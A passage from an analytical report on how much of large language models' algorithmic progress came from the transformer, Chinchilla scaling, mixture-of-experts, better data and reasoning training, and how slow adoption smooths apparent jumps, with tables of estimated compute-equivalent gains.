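These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they didn't. Under the rule, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have about 500 billion parameters, but OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion and trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, the gain is about threefold over GPT-3's actual proportions, compared with 11-fold over the proportions under Kaplan's rule.

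### Dividing the credit

To reconstruct the whole period, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute that notable models used each year, which on their trend was about 10²² FLOP in 2023. They then multiplied the gains, after shrinking the smaller ones to allow for overlap:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log-gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
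| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |

This is far more concentrated than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, in which the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the total. They estimated its average gain across all the models in their data, including many small ones, and attributed most other progress to the passage of time. But if the gain grows with compute, it has no single value. The transformer's advantage would be roughly 11 times larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²² FLOP.

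The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small improvements could explain some of the difference. Even if they explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for 72 percent of the gain on a log scale.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the remaining 2.6-fold gain as an estimate of progress that doesn't depend on scale, which is about 9 percent a year over 11 years. That rate would make routine progress extremely slow, but the estimate probably errs in counting mixture-of-experts as scale-invariant.

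### How one invention can look like steady progress

These results put numbers on Byrnes's example of a developer who switched to the transformer and then only added compute. Suppose a lab did this in 2017 and used 4.1 times more compute every year. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to compute to the power 0.35, each year multiplies the gain by

$$4.1^{0.35} \approx 1.64$$

This matches the 63 percent a year that Gundlach and colleagues report. In six years the lab would appear to make 19-fold algorithmic progress without any new algorithm, but it would show no progress when measured against the 2017 transformer.

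The difference comes from the reference algorithm, the older method that the new one is measured against. Against an LSTM, the growth rate shows how quickly the compute needed to match the latest models with the old network would increase. Against a recent transformer, it shows whether labs are still finding better methods. A forecaster who uses the LSTM rate to judge whether labs are still finding better methods will expect inventions that may never come. The forecast will also fail if spending slows. If compute only doubled each year, the measured rate of improvement over the same transformer would be 27 percent a year instead of 63.

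A statistical study could avoid this mistake by comparing models that used the same compute in different years, but compute has grown so steadily that it is hard to separate from the date. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in progress after the transformer's release. Either a series of new methods or one method whose advantage kept growing would produce that pattern. In their later work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues acknowledged progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this and assumed it was not.

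*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, uses the first version of the reconstruction to compare the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with what would have happened if compute had stayed fixed. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

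The 13-month figure averages two very different periods. Forethought points out that the transformer accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain. The remaining 2.6-fold gain implies a doubling time of nearly six years. So at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the reconstructed history shows a huge improvement in 2017 and very little afterward, even though progress looks fairly smooth when compute grows.

Even so, progress might continue if compute stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past improvements mostly favoured large models, but suggest that researchers found such methods because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed compute budget, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that help small models.

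The NanoGPT speedrun somewhat supports this idea, since its contestants found dozens of ways to improve a small model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Much of this fall came after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, which ended in 2023, so their finding of slow progress on small models may reflect what researchers were working on more than what was possible.

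### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in the scaling experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure for 2023 relies on extrapolating the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

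The split of the gain among innovations is more robust than the total. If only the transformer's gain changes, its share of the log-gain rises from 64 percent at the bottom of that range to 78 percent at the top.

The curves fit the data closely, so most of the uncertainty comes from whether each network was trained as well as it could be. For example, the best published recipe for LSTMs used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size takes about eight times the compute, which is as large as the measured difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer at a loss of 5.3.

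The team tuned every network's learning rate at many sizes and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better way to scale LSTMs could reduce the 352-fold gain, particularly if it helped large LSTMs more than small ones. The comparison also uses a standard LSTM and leaves out variants developed after 2018.

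Other choices could bias the results in the opposite direction. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments would miss any advantage that appears only in longer texts. This may be why rotary encoding did no better, since its inventors designed it for long and variable inputs.

Counting operations also leaves out some useful inventions. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, but it hardly changes the number of operations. Methods that make large training runs more stable or let thousands of chips work together also get almost no credit by this measure, though some of the largest transformers might never have finished training without them.

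The finding that small models improved slowly also conflicts with some evidence from finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold over its sample period, and that technical progress mattered most below the frontier. Only a 7.5-fold gain came from advances that all developers shared, and the rest came from individual developers' techniques and differences between models. The two studies measure different things, since a developer can make a small model more capable in ways that wouldn't help it predict a fixed sample of web text. The ablation results therefore may not apply to everything a small model can do.

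### Mixture-of-experts

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues treated as constant came from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model store more without more computation per token. The team used a twofold gain based on earlier papers and didn't test the design themselves.

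Forethought argues that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute. It relies partly on *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 300 models trained at the Chinese company Ant Group. The study found that the gain rises with compute and as each token uses a smaller share of the experts. It predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts for each token.

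To check the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is much stronger evidence than an extrapolation, but it is only one comparison and doesn't show how the gain changes at larger scales.

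Other estimates of the gain vary widely. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) put it at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵, using smaller experts than usual and extrapolating from models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, used experts of the usual size and gave an example of a 40 percent saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a gain of only 1.7-fold. Ant Group's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) found a gain of about threefold at 10²¹ FLOP.

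All four papers agree that the gain grows, but it grows slowly:

| Source | Gain | Growth per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | over 7× at 10²² FLOP | roughly 25–30% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× at 10²⁰, over 40× beyond 10²⁵ | about 15% |
| *Every FLOP Counts* | 3× at 10²¹, over 3.5× at 10²⁴ | about 5% |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 120 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. The benefit of mixture-of-experts also depends on scale, but much less.

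Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, finding that the advantage of mixture-of-experts shrinks as models grow and that ordinary models eventually do better. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the fixed amount of training text in that study. Mixture-of-experts models need more text to do well, so their advantage shrinks if a developer enlarges the model without adding text, but grows if both increase. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adds that in some conditions more experts mainly shift the scaling curve without making it steeper.

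Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold one would reduce the combined share of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction from 88 to about 77 percent. But if mixture-of-experts counts as scale-dependent, the share of all scale-dependent changes rises to about 97 percent. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better recipes came after 2023, outside their period. It is therefore reasonable to leave them out of the historical total, but the twofold figure is a poor guide to more recent progress.

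### Advances that need compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar division. They called an advance compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at small scale but brings large benefits at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally everywhere. Their estimates for training, mostly from the original papers, put the largest gains in the first group:

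| Advance | Gain | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | Dependent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | Independent |

On a logarithmic scale, the dependent advances account for 86 to 89 percent of the gain in this table. The figure from Gundlach and colleagues is 88 percent, but their list contains different methods, so the agreement means less than it seems to.

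Some of the estimates are also rough. The transformer's range comes from comparing the compute of the first transformers with that of rival translation systems that did about as well. This at least uses real systems from 2017. The 11-fold figure for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the training of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which also differed in their data, chips and many other methods. The sevenfold figure is more credible because it comes from a controlled comparison.

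Sanderson and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They couldn't test the transformer itself or mixture-of-experts, so they used sparse attention and multi-query attention as examples of compute-dependent advances. (The first lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones. The second saves memory, mainly when the finished model is in use.)

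| Method | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The first two methods improved with size, as predicted, but neither beat the baseline. The methods whose benefit was supposed to be independent of size lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled. If that trend continued, the advantage would soon disappear, though two sizes are far too few to establish a trend. The team also stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000, so some of the gain may come only from faster early learning. The results suggest that model size matters, but they don't support a clean division between methods that depend on it and methods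 that don't.

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, concluded in the guest post for Epoch AI that the most valuable advances take a lot of compute to discover. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The LSTM results support Davidson's objection. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve using models small enough to train on 2017 hardware. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which went on sale that year. An advance that brings most of its benefit at large scale can still show up in small models if researchers test several sizes and compare the slopes.

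### Concentration, jumps and prediction

This evidence bears most directly on concentration, one of the three meanings of smoothness. In the reconstruction, the switch to the transformer accounts for well over half of the log-gain at 2023 compute, and reasonable changes to the exponent don't alter that. This supports Byrnes's claim that the core learning method has improved mainly through a few events. The transformer's share would fall if the omitted improvements contributed far more than the remaining factor of 6.5, but even another 100-fold gain beyond the reconstructed total would leave it with nearly half.

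The evidence on jumps is less clear. According to Forethought, the first version of the reconstruction put the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold at the compute in use when it appeared. If every developer had switched at once, the compute needed to reach a given loss should have fallen as much as it would in about nine years at the later rate of progress, 63 percent a year. Ho and colleagues found a much smaller average gain for the transformer, and only weak signs of a break in 2017. The 91-fold figure is an extrapolation and may be too high. Alternatively, the full drop may never have appeared in the record because few developers trained LSTMs with that much compute, or because they switched gradually. Experiments on rebuilt models can't distinguish between these explanations, because they show what a method could do but not when developers adopted it.

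The same experiments help with prediction only after a method exists. Someone who measured the two slopes in 2018 could have used expected spending on compute to forecast that the transformer's lead would widen, and roughly how fast. But a forecaster in 2016 could not have learned from the slopes of existing networks that a steeper one was a year away. The Chinchilla correction doesn't help estimate how often such changes arrive either, because it fixed a particular mistake that nobody can fix again. That leaves one new network design with a clearly steeper curve in the eleven years to 2023, so the average wait could be anywhere from a few years to several decades.

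## How much of the gain came from data and from training models to reason

Gundlach and colleagues compared networks by how well they predict a fixed kind of text. This comparison leaves out most of the effect of better training data and of training models to reason before they answer, both of which matter a great deal for finished models.

### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include any improvement that compute doesn't explain, including gains from better data. Training the same model on a trillion tokens of textbooks takes as much compute as training it on a trillion tokens of spam. If the textbooks produce a better model, developers need less compute to reach a given test score, and the saving is counted as algorithmic.

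Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can make the saving in compute look enormous. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute, a gain of over 30-fold. But the 3 percent excludes the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but not necessarily the compute needed to build a better one.

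The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress in recent years came from improvements in data. Millidge's best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba that has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but gets far better results. Millidge credits a larger dataset that closely matches what the tests measure, and suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

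Training on textbooks can improve a model's exam results without making it better at predicting ordinary web pages. This matters for interpreting the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who explained most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, on a log scale, without better data. Their result may seem to show that data contributed little, but it concerns loss on a fixed body of text, as does the estimate they set out to explain. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied to such readings that the team doesn't claim to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

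### Separating data from methods

As a simple test, Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han published such an experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes started with GPT-2's and ended with that of OLMo-2, an open model. The first dataset was OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the last was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

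They trained combinations of recipe and dataset with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Data accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a log scale if the separate gains from data and the training recipe are added. However, those separate gains multiply to 44-fold, three times the gain from changing both together. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But effects on test scores can add up even if compute savings don't multiply. On these figures, data matters more whichever change comes first. A developer who already had the 2025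 data would gain only about 1.25-fold from the new recipe, while one who already had the new recipe would gain about fourfold from the data.

The result also depends on which tests are used. Models trained on the Pile, a later dataset that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that the Pile's variety did little to raise scores because the benchmarks use ordinary English prose.

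Their main caution is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose text carefully, but a large model can use more mediocre text. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model must train on the same pages dozens of times. They also argue that many changes to models were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

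Evidence from larger models suggests that data selection still helps, although the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with over 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Selecting web pages that resemble benchmark questions brought a 4.7-fold gain over unfiltered data and a 2.1-fold gain over a strong existing filter. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30 percent at 10²³.

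Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Advancement or Acceleration?* that such gains can last when the original training text differs from what the test rewards, because better selection can then raise the best performance a model could ever reach. If the two already match, selection only helps the model reach its best performance sooner. In one experiment, the training text and the test gave equal weight to the same seven sources. Five methods for choosing better weights produced average perplexities (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 19.66 to 20.17, while equal weights gave 19.71.

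When better data raises the best result a model can reach, the compute-equivalent gain grows with scale. Once a model passes the best result possible with the old data, no amount of compute on the old data will match it. So the gain from better data can also depend on scale, even though strict filtering helps large models less.

### Where nanochat's savings came from

Byrnes made a rougher attempt to divide the credit, using the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he suggests this split:

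| Source | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular chips and setups | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

He expects data to matter here because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a curated set of educational web pages, and the comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Byrnes offers these numbers only as one plausible way to reach 600. If hardware became 11 times cheaper, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates, the other three factors would multiply to about 55 instead of 100. Still, eightfold is close to what Patel and Han measured. They found a fourfold gain from adding new data to a new recipe and a 12-fold gain from data alone.

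It is harder to separate data from methods in finished models. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as evidence of better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, because the models differed in both data and algorithms.

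### Whether data work is many small gains, and whether it can run out

Most data work fits Hanson's picture of many modest improvements. Developers remove duplicates, adjust the mix of sources, train better filters and buy examples of particular skills. The 4.7-fold gain from matching text to benchmarks multiplies a gain of about 2.2-fold from the older filter by one of 2.1-fold from the newer filter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a reported OpenAI project that pays former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. These examples are useful for finance, but most other jobs would still need their own. Progress from this kind of work should be fairly smooth as long as labs keep paying for it.

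Distillation is an exception, since this one technique can bring a very large gain. Nobody seems to have published a record of data improvements as detailed as the NanoGPT speedrun's, so we can't say how common such large gains are.

Some of these gains can run out. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Once filters reliably find its best pages, better filtering can add little. Labs can generate more text with AI, but Patel and Han didn't test how well that works.

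Better methods can also get more out of a fixed supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited models to 200 million training tokens and tested which recipes kept improving with more compute. The best recipe combined the outputs of several separately trained models. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match this recipe's estimated limit. This would help a lab with plenty of chips and too little text, but it saves data by using more compute, so it isn't a compute-equivalent gain of the usual kind.

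Forethought expects data quality to become the more important limit. So far, labs have mostly brought their data closer to the quality of the best human work, by filtering out poor text or paying experts. To go further, AI systems will have to create examples better than any that people have made. Forethought expects this to slow progress once but not stop it, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can already produce examples that are better than human ones.

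This argument about the future has little direct evidence behind it. One relevant example comes from Forethought, which thinks a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

### Reasoning training as a possible breakthrough

Training models to reason is the strongest recent candidate for a breakthrough. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers typically train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

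Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They first fitted an S-shaped curve, $S(C)$, to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pretraining compute $C$. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model it was probably built from:

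$$\text{gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{C_{\text{original model}}}$$

For o1 and GPT-4o, this gives a gain of about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Other tests and models gave broadly similar results. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. The extra training probably increased compute by less than 20 percent.

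A tenfold gain would just meet this report's definition of a breakthrough, but the estimate combines two effects, because reasoning models are better trained and also use more compute on each answer. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched on and off, and found that the two effects contributed about equally on a log scale, which leaves a gain of roughly threefold from the training itself. Extended thinking also made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so some of the compute saved in training is used up each time someone runs the model.

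The gain also varies widely by task. About 10 percent of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. But they may have underestimated the gain from reasoning, because their curve doesn't account for other improvements in pretraining.

Crediting this gain to either algorithms or data is partly arbitrary. Millidge counts reasoning training as the main recent algorithmic change, but notes that it depends on suitable problems and on models already good enough to solve some of them. The method and the problems would each have been much less useful without the other.

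### A step or a steeper slope

The timing at first seems to count against reasoning training as the cause of a jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its combined index of benchmarks to April 2024, five months before o1's release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also finds a change before o1 in the length of task that models can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. In repeated refits that left out some models, 95 percent of the estimated dates for that change fell before mid-May 2024.

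These early dates may result from requiring two straight lines to meet, since a sudden jump then pushes their meeting point back to before the jump. In Epoch AI's later data, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the one for other models in September 2024, and it rose about 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in February 2024, although no reasoning model existed then. Labs may also have used some reinforcement learning before o1, as one reader of the METR analysis suggested.

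Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, though it had little data from before o1.

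In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the index rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Reasoning models also started 4.7 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026, their trend was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The initial jump accounted for about a quarter of that difference, and the faster rate for the rest. The size of the jump is uncertain because the prediction intervals for the two lines overlap in September 2024.

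The steeper slope is hard to attribute to one invention because labs expanded reinforcement learning, improved its methods and let models think for longer, all at the same time. One new method may have made many smaller improvements possible, as Muon did in the speedrun, or labs may simply have raised spending on reasoning training from a low base.

In the second case, the faster trend should eventually slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of base-model and reasoning progress, and suggests that reasoning progress might start to level off soon. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of this by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored slightly above the straight-line trend for reasoning models. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where labs can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may be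 smaller in other fields.

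## How slow adoption spreads one invention over years

A new method can be far better than the old one without causing a jump in measured progress, because developers rarely switch all at once. Someone publishes the idea and tests it on small models. Then a team has to show that it works at scale, programmers write software that runs it efficiently on thousands of chips, and other labs decide whether to risk using it. Delays like these may explain why the transformer's arrival barely shows in the estimates by Ho and colleagues, although Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage in 2017 far above tenfold.

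### From first paper to general use

| Method | First published | First large-scale or commercial use | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 (2 years) | Transformer, June 2017 (2.8 years) |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3 on sale, June 2020 (3 years) | ChatGPT, November 2022 (5.4 years) |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017, in its modern form | Google's GShard, June 2020 (3.4 years) | Most frontier models released in 2025 (8 years) |
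| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 (2.4 years) | Falcon and StarCoder, 2023 (3.5 years) |
| Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 (7 months) | Most leading open models, October 2026 (22 months) |

Attention began as an addition to the recurrent translation networks of 2014, which read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence, so a chip could process all the words of a passage at once. Researchers took nearly three years to find this use of attention, which was much more valuable than the original one.

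Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3 took about 8,000 times as much compute. The length of the lag depends on which product you count as adoption. ChatGPT came out more than five years after the paper, but Google had added a transformer called BERT to its search engine by October 2019.

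Mixture-of-experts took longest, partly because developers had to build so much around it. Hernanz (2026) describes the main difficulty in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*. A router soon starts picking a few experts more often, and because those get the most training, it picks them even more. Developers first added a penalty for uneven loads, and later a correction that they adjust after every training step. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, describes parallel work on routers, load balancing, and moving tokens between chips. The published evidence was also discouraging. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage would disappear in large models. By 2025, over 60 percent of new frontier models used the design, according to Dubach in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

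Multi-query attention saves memory, which few people needed to do in 2019. Its inventor tested it on models too small for memory to matter much, as Henry Josephson explains in his guest post for Epoch AI. It also made models slightly worse. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that two later variants, grouped-query attention in May 2023 and latent attention in May 2024, recovered most of that loss. Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 2 only two months after its publication, because its purpose was already widely understood.

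Muon's history is the best documented and the fastest. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) benchmarked it in *Muon* on a transformer with 124 million parameters. Two months later, a team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it on much larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that its advantage shrank in these runs because some parameters kept growing. The team fixed this with weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and by adjusting the size of each update to the shape of the matrix it changes. They also had to write new software, because large training runs split their matrices among many chips and Muon needs a whole matrix at once, unlike AdamW, which can update each parameter separately.

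With these changes they trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. The software still wasn't ready for the largest runs. *Dion* (2025) calculated that at the scale of Meta's Llama 3 405B, the software would repeat much of its computation on different chips. In July 2025 Moonshot nevertheless used Muon, with one more stability fix, to train the trillion-parameter *Kimi K2* (2025).

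Other labs followed within about a year. Muon became part of PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and PyTorch describes how to use it in DeepSpeed, a library for training across many chips. DeepSeek chose Muon for most of its V4 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster and more stable training as the reason. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Muon was clearly overrepresented relative to AdamW among the top models whose optimizer is known. Some developers hadn't switched, including Nvidia with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

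### What a tenfold gain looks like in an average

Suppose a new method cuts training compute tenfold, and its share of new models follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that goes from 10 to 90 percent in four years. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters then rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so it triples every year. If $t$ is the number of years since half the models used the method, the share is

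$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kt}}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 81}{4} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

Each adopter has a log-gain of 1 in base 10 and everyone else has 0, so the average log-gain is simply $s(t)$. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where its slope is $k/4$, or 0.275 a year. The fastest the average can grow from this source is therefore

$$10^{0.275} \approx 1.9 \text{ times a year}$$

| Year | Share of models using the method | Average gain | Growth since the year before |
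|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3× | |
| 1 | 25% | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 50% | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 3 | 75% | 5.6× | 1.8× |
| 4 | 90% | 7.9× | 1.4× |

(Averaging the compute itself, instead of its logarithm, gives a slightly lower peak of about 1.8.)

The first lab to switch got the whole tenfold gain in a single training run, but the average across the field shows four years of good but unremarkable progress. Faster adoption smooths the gain much less. The average grows 3.2-fold in its fastest twelve months if adoption takes two years to spread from 10 to 90 percent, and 6.3-fold if it takes one year.

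Studies that pool many models measure something close to this average. A statistical fit in which efficiency depends only on the date gives every model from a given year the same efficiency, so early and late adopters both appear as scatter around a smooth line. MIT CSAIL, summarizing 2024 work by Ho and colleagues, reports that the transformer's gain was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress, yet the study found no sign that progress had sped up or slowed down. These findings are compatible because two years of extra progress, spread along the curve above, would briefly raise the logarithmic rate of progress by at most about 55 percent. Ho and colleagues had too little data to detect a change that modest.

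MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws its trend only through models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. By this measure, the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in the pooled estimate. A trend through these record-holders reflects a new method as soon as one developer uses it well, but much of the difference must come from other causes, since the newer figure covers later stages of training and more recent years.

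The gap is wider when the average includes people outside the leading labs. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that the models adopted in computer-science papers are 4.9 years old on average, and that the most common was ResNet-152, an image network from 2015. Most of these researchers adapt existing models rather than train large ones, so their lag is weak evidence about the leading labs. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) found that scientists' use of newer language models peaks sooner after release, so the lag outside the labs may be shrinking too.

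### How quickly labs copied reasoning training

The clearest recent test of how fast leading labs copy each other began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Raschka, who writes about model designs, dates DeepSeek's answer, R1, to January 2025, and *CurveShift* (2026) lists the release dates of the others:

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
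| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | 7 |

Some of these companies had released experimental versions by December 2024, so even these lags are slightly too long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that DeepSeek seemed to match o1 with less training compute. By July 2025 reasoning training was so common that *Born To Be Agentic*, an article on Kimi K2, described a model without it as going against the trend.

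Adoption that takes only half a year does little to hide a sudden gain. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the time of o1's release, roughly as the calculation above predicts for a large gain that spreads within a year.

However, reasoning training was unusually easy to copy. Developers add it to a model they already have, so DeepSeek could build R1 on V3, which it had released a month earlier, and the extra training was cheap. OpenAI had also removed the main uncertainty by showing that the approach worked. The idea was older, though. In March 2022, two and a half years before o1, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a simpler way to train a model on its own successful reasoning.

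### Whether the next lag will be shorter

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the next lag will be short because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, a lab willing to bet on it could train a very large model almost at once.

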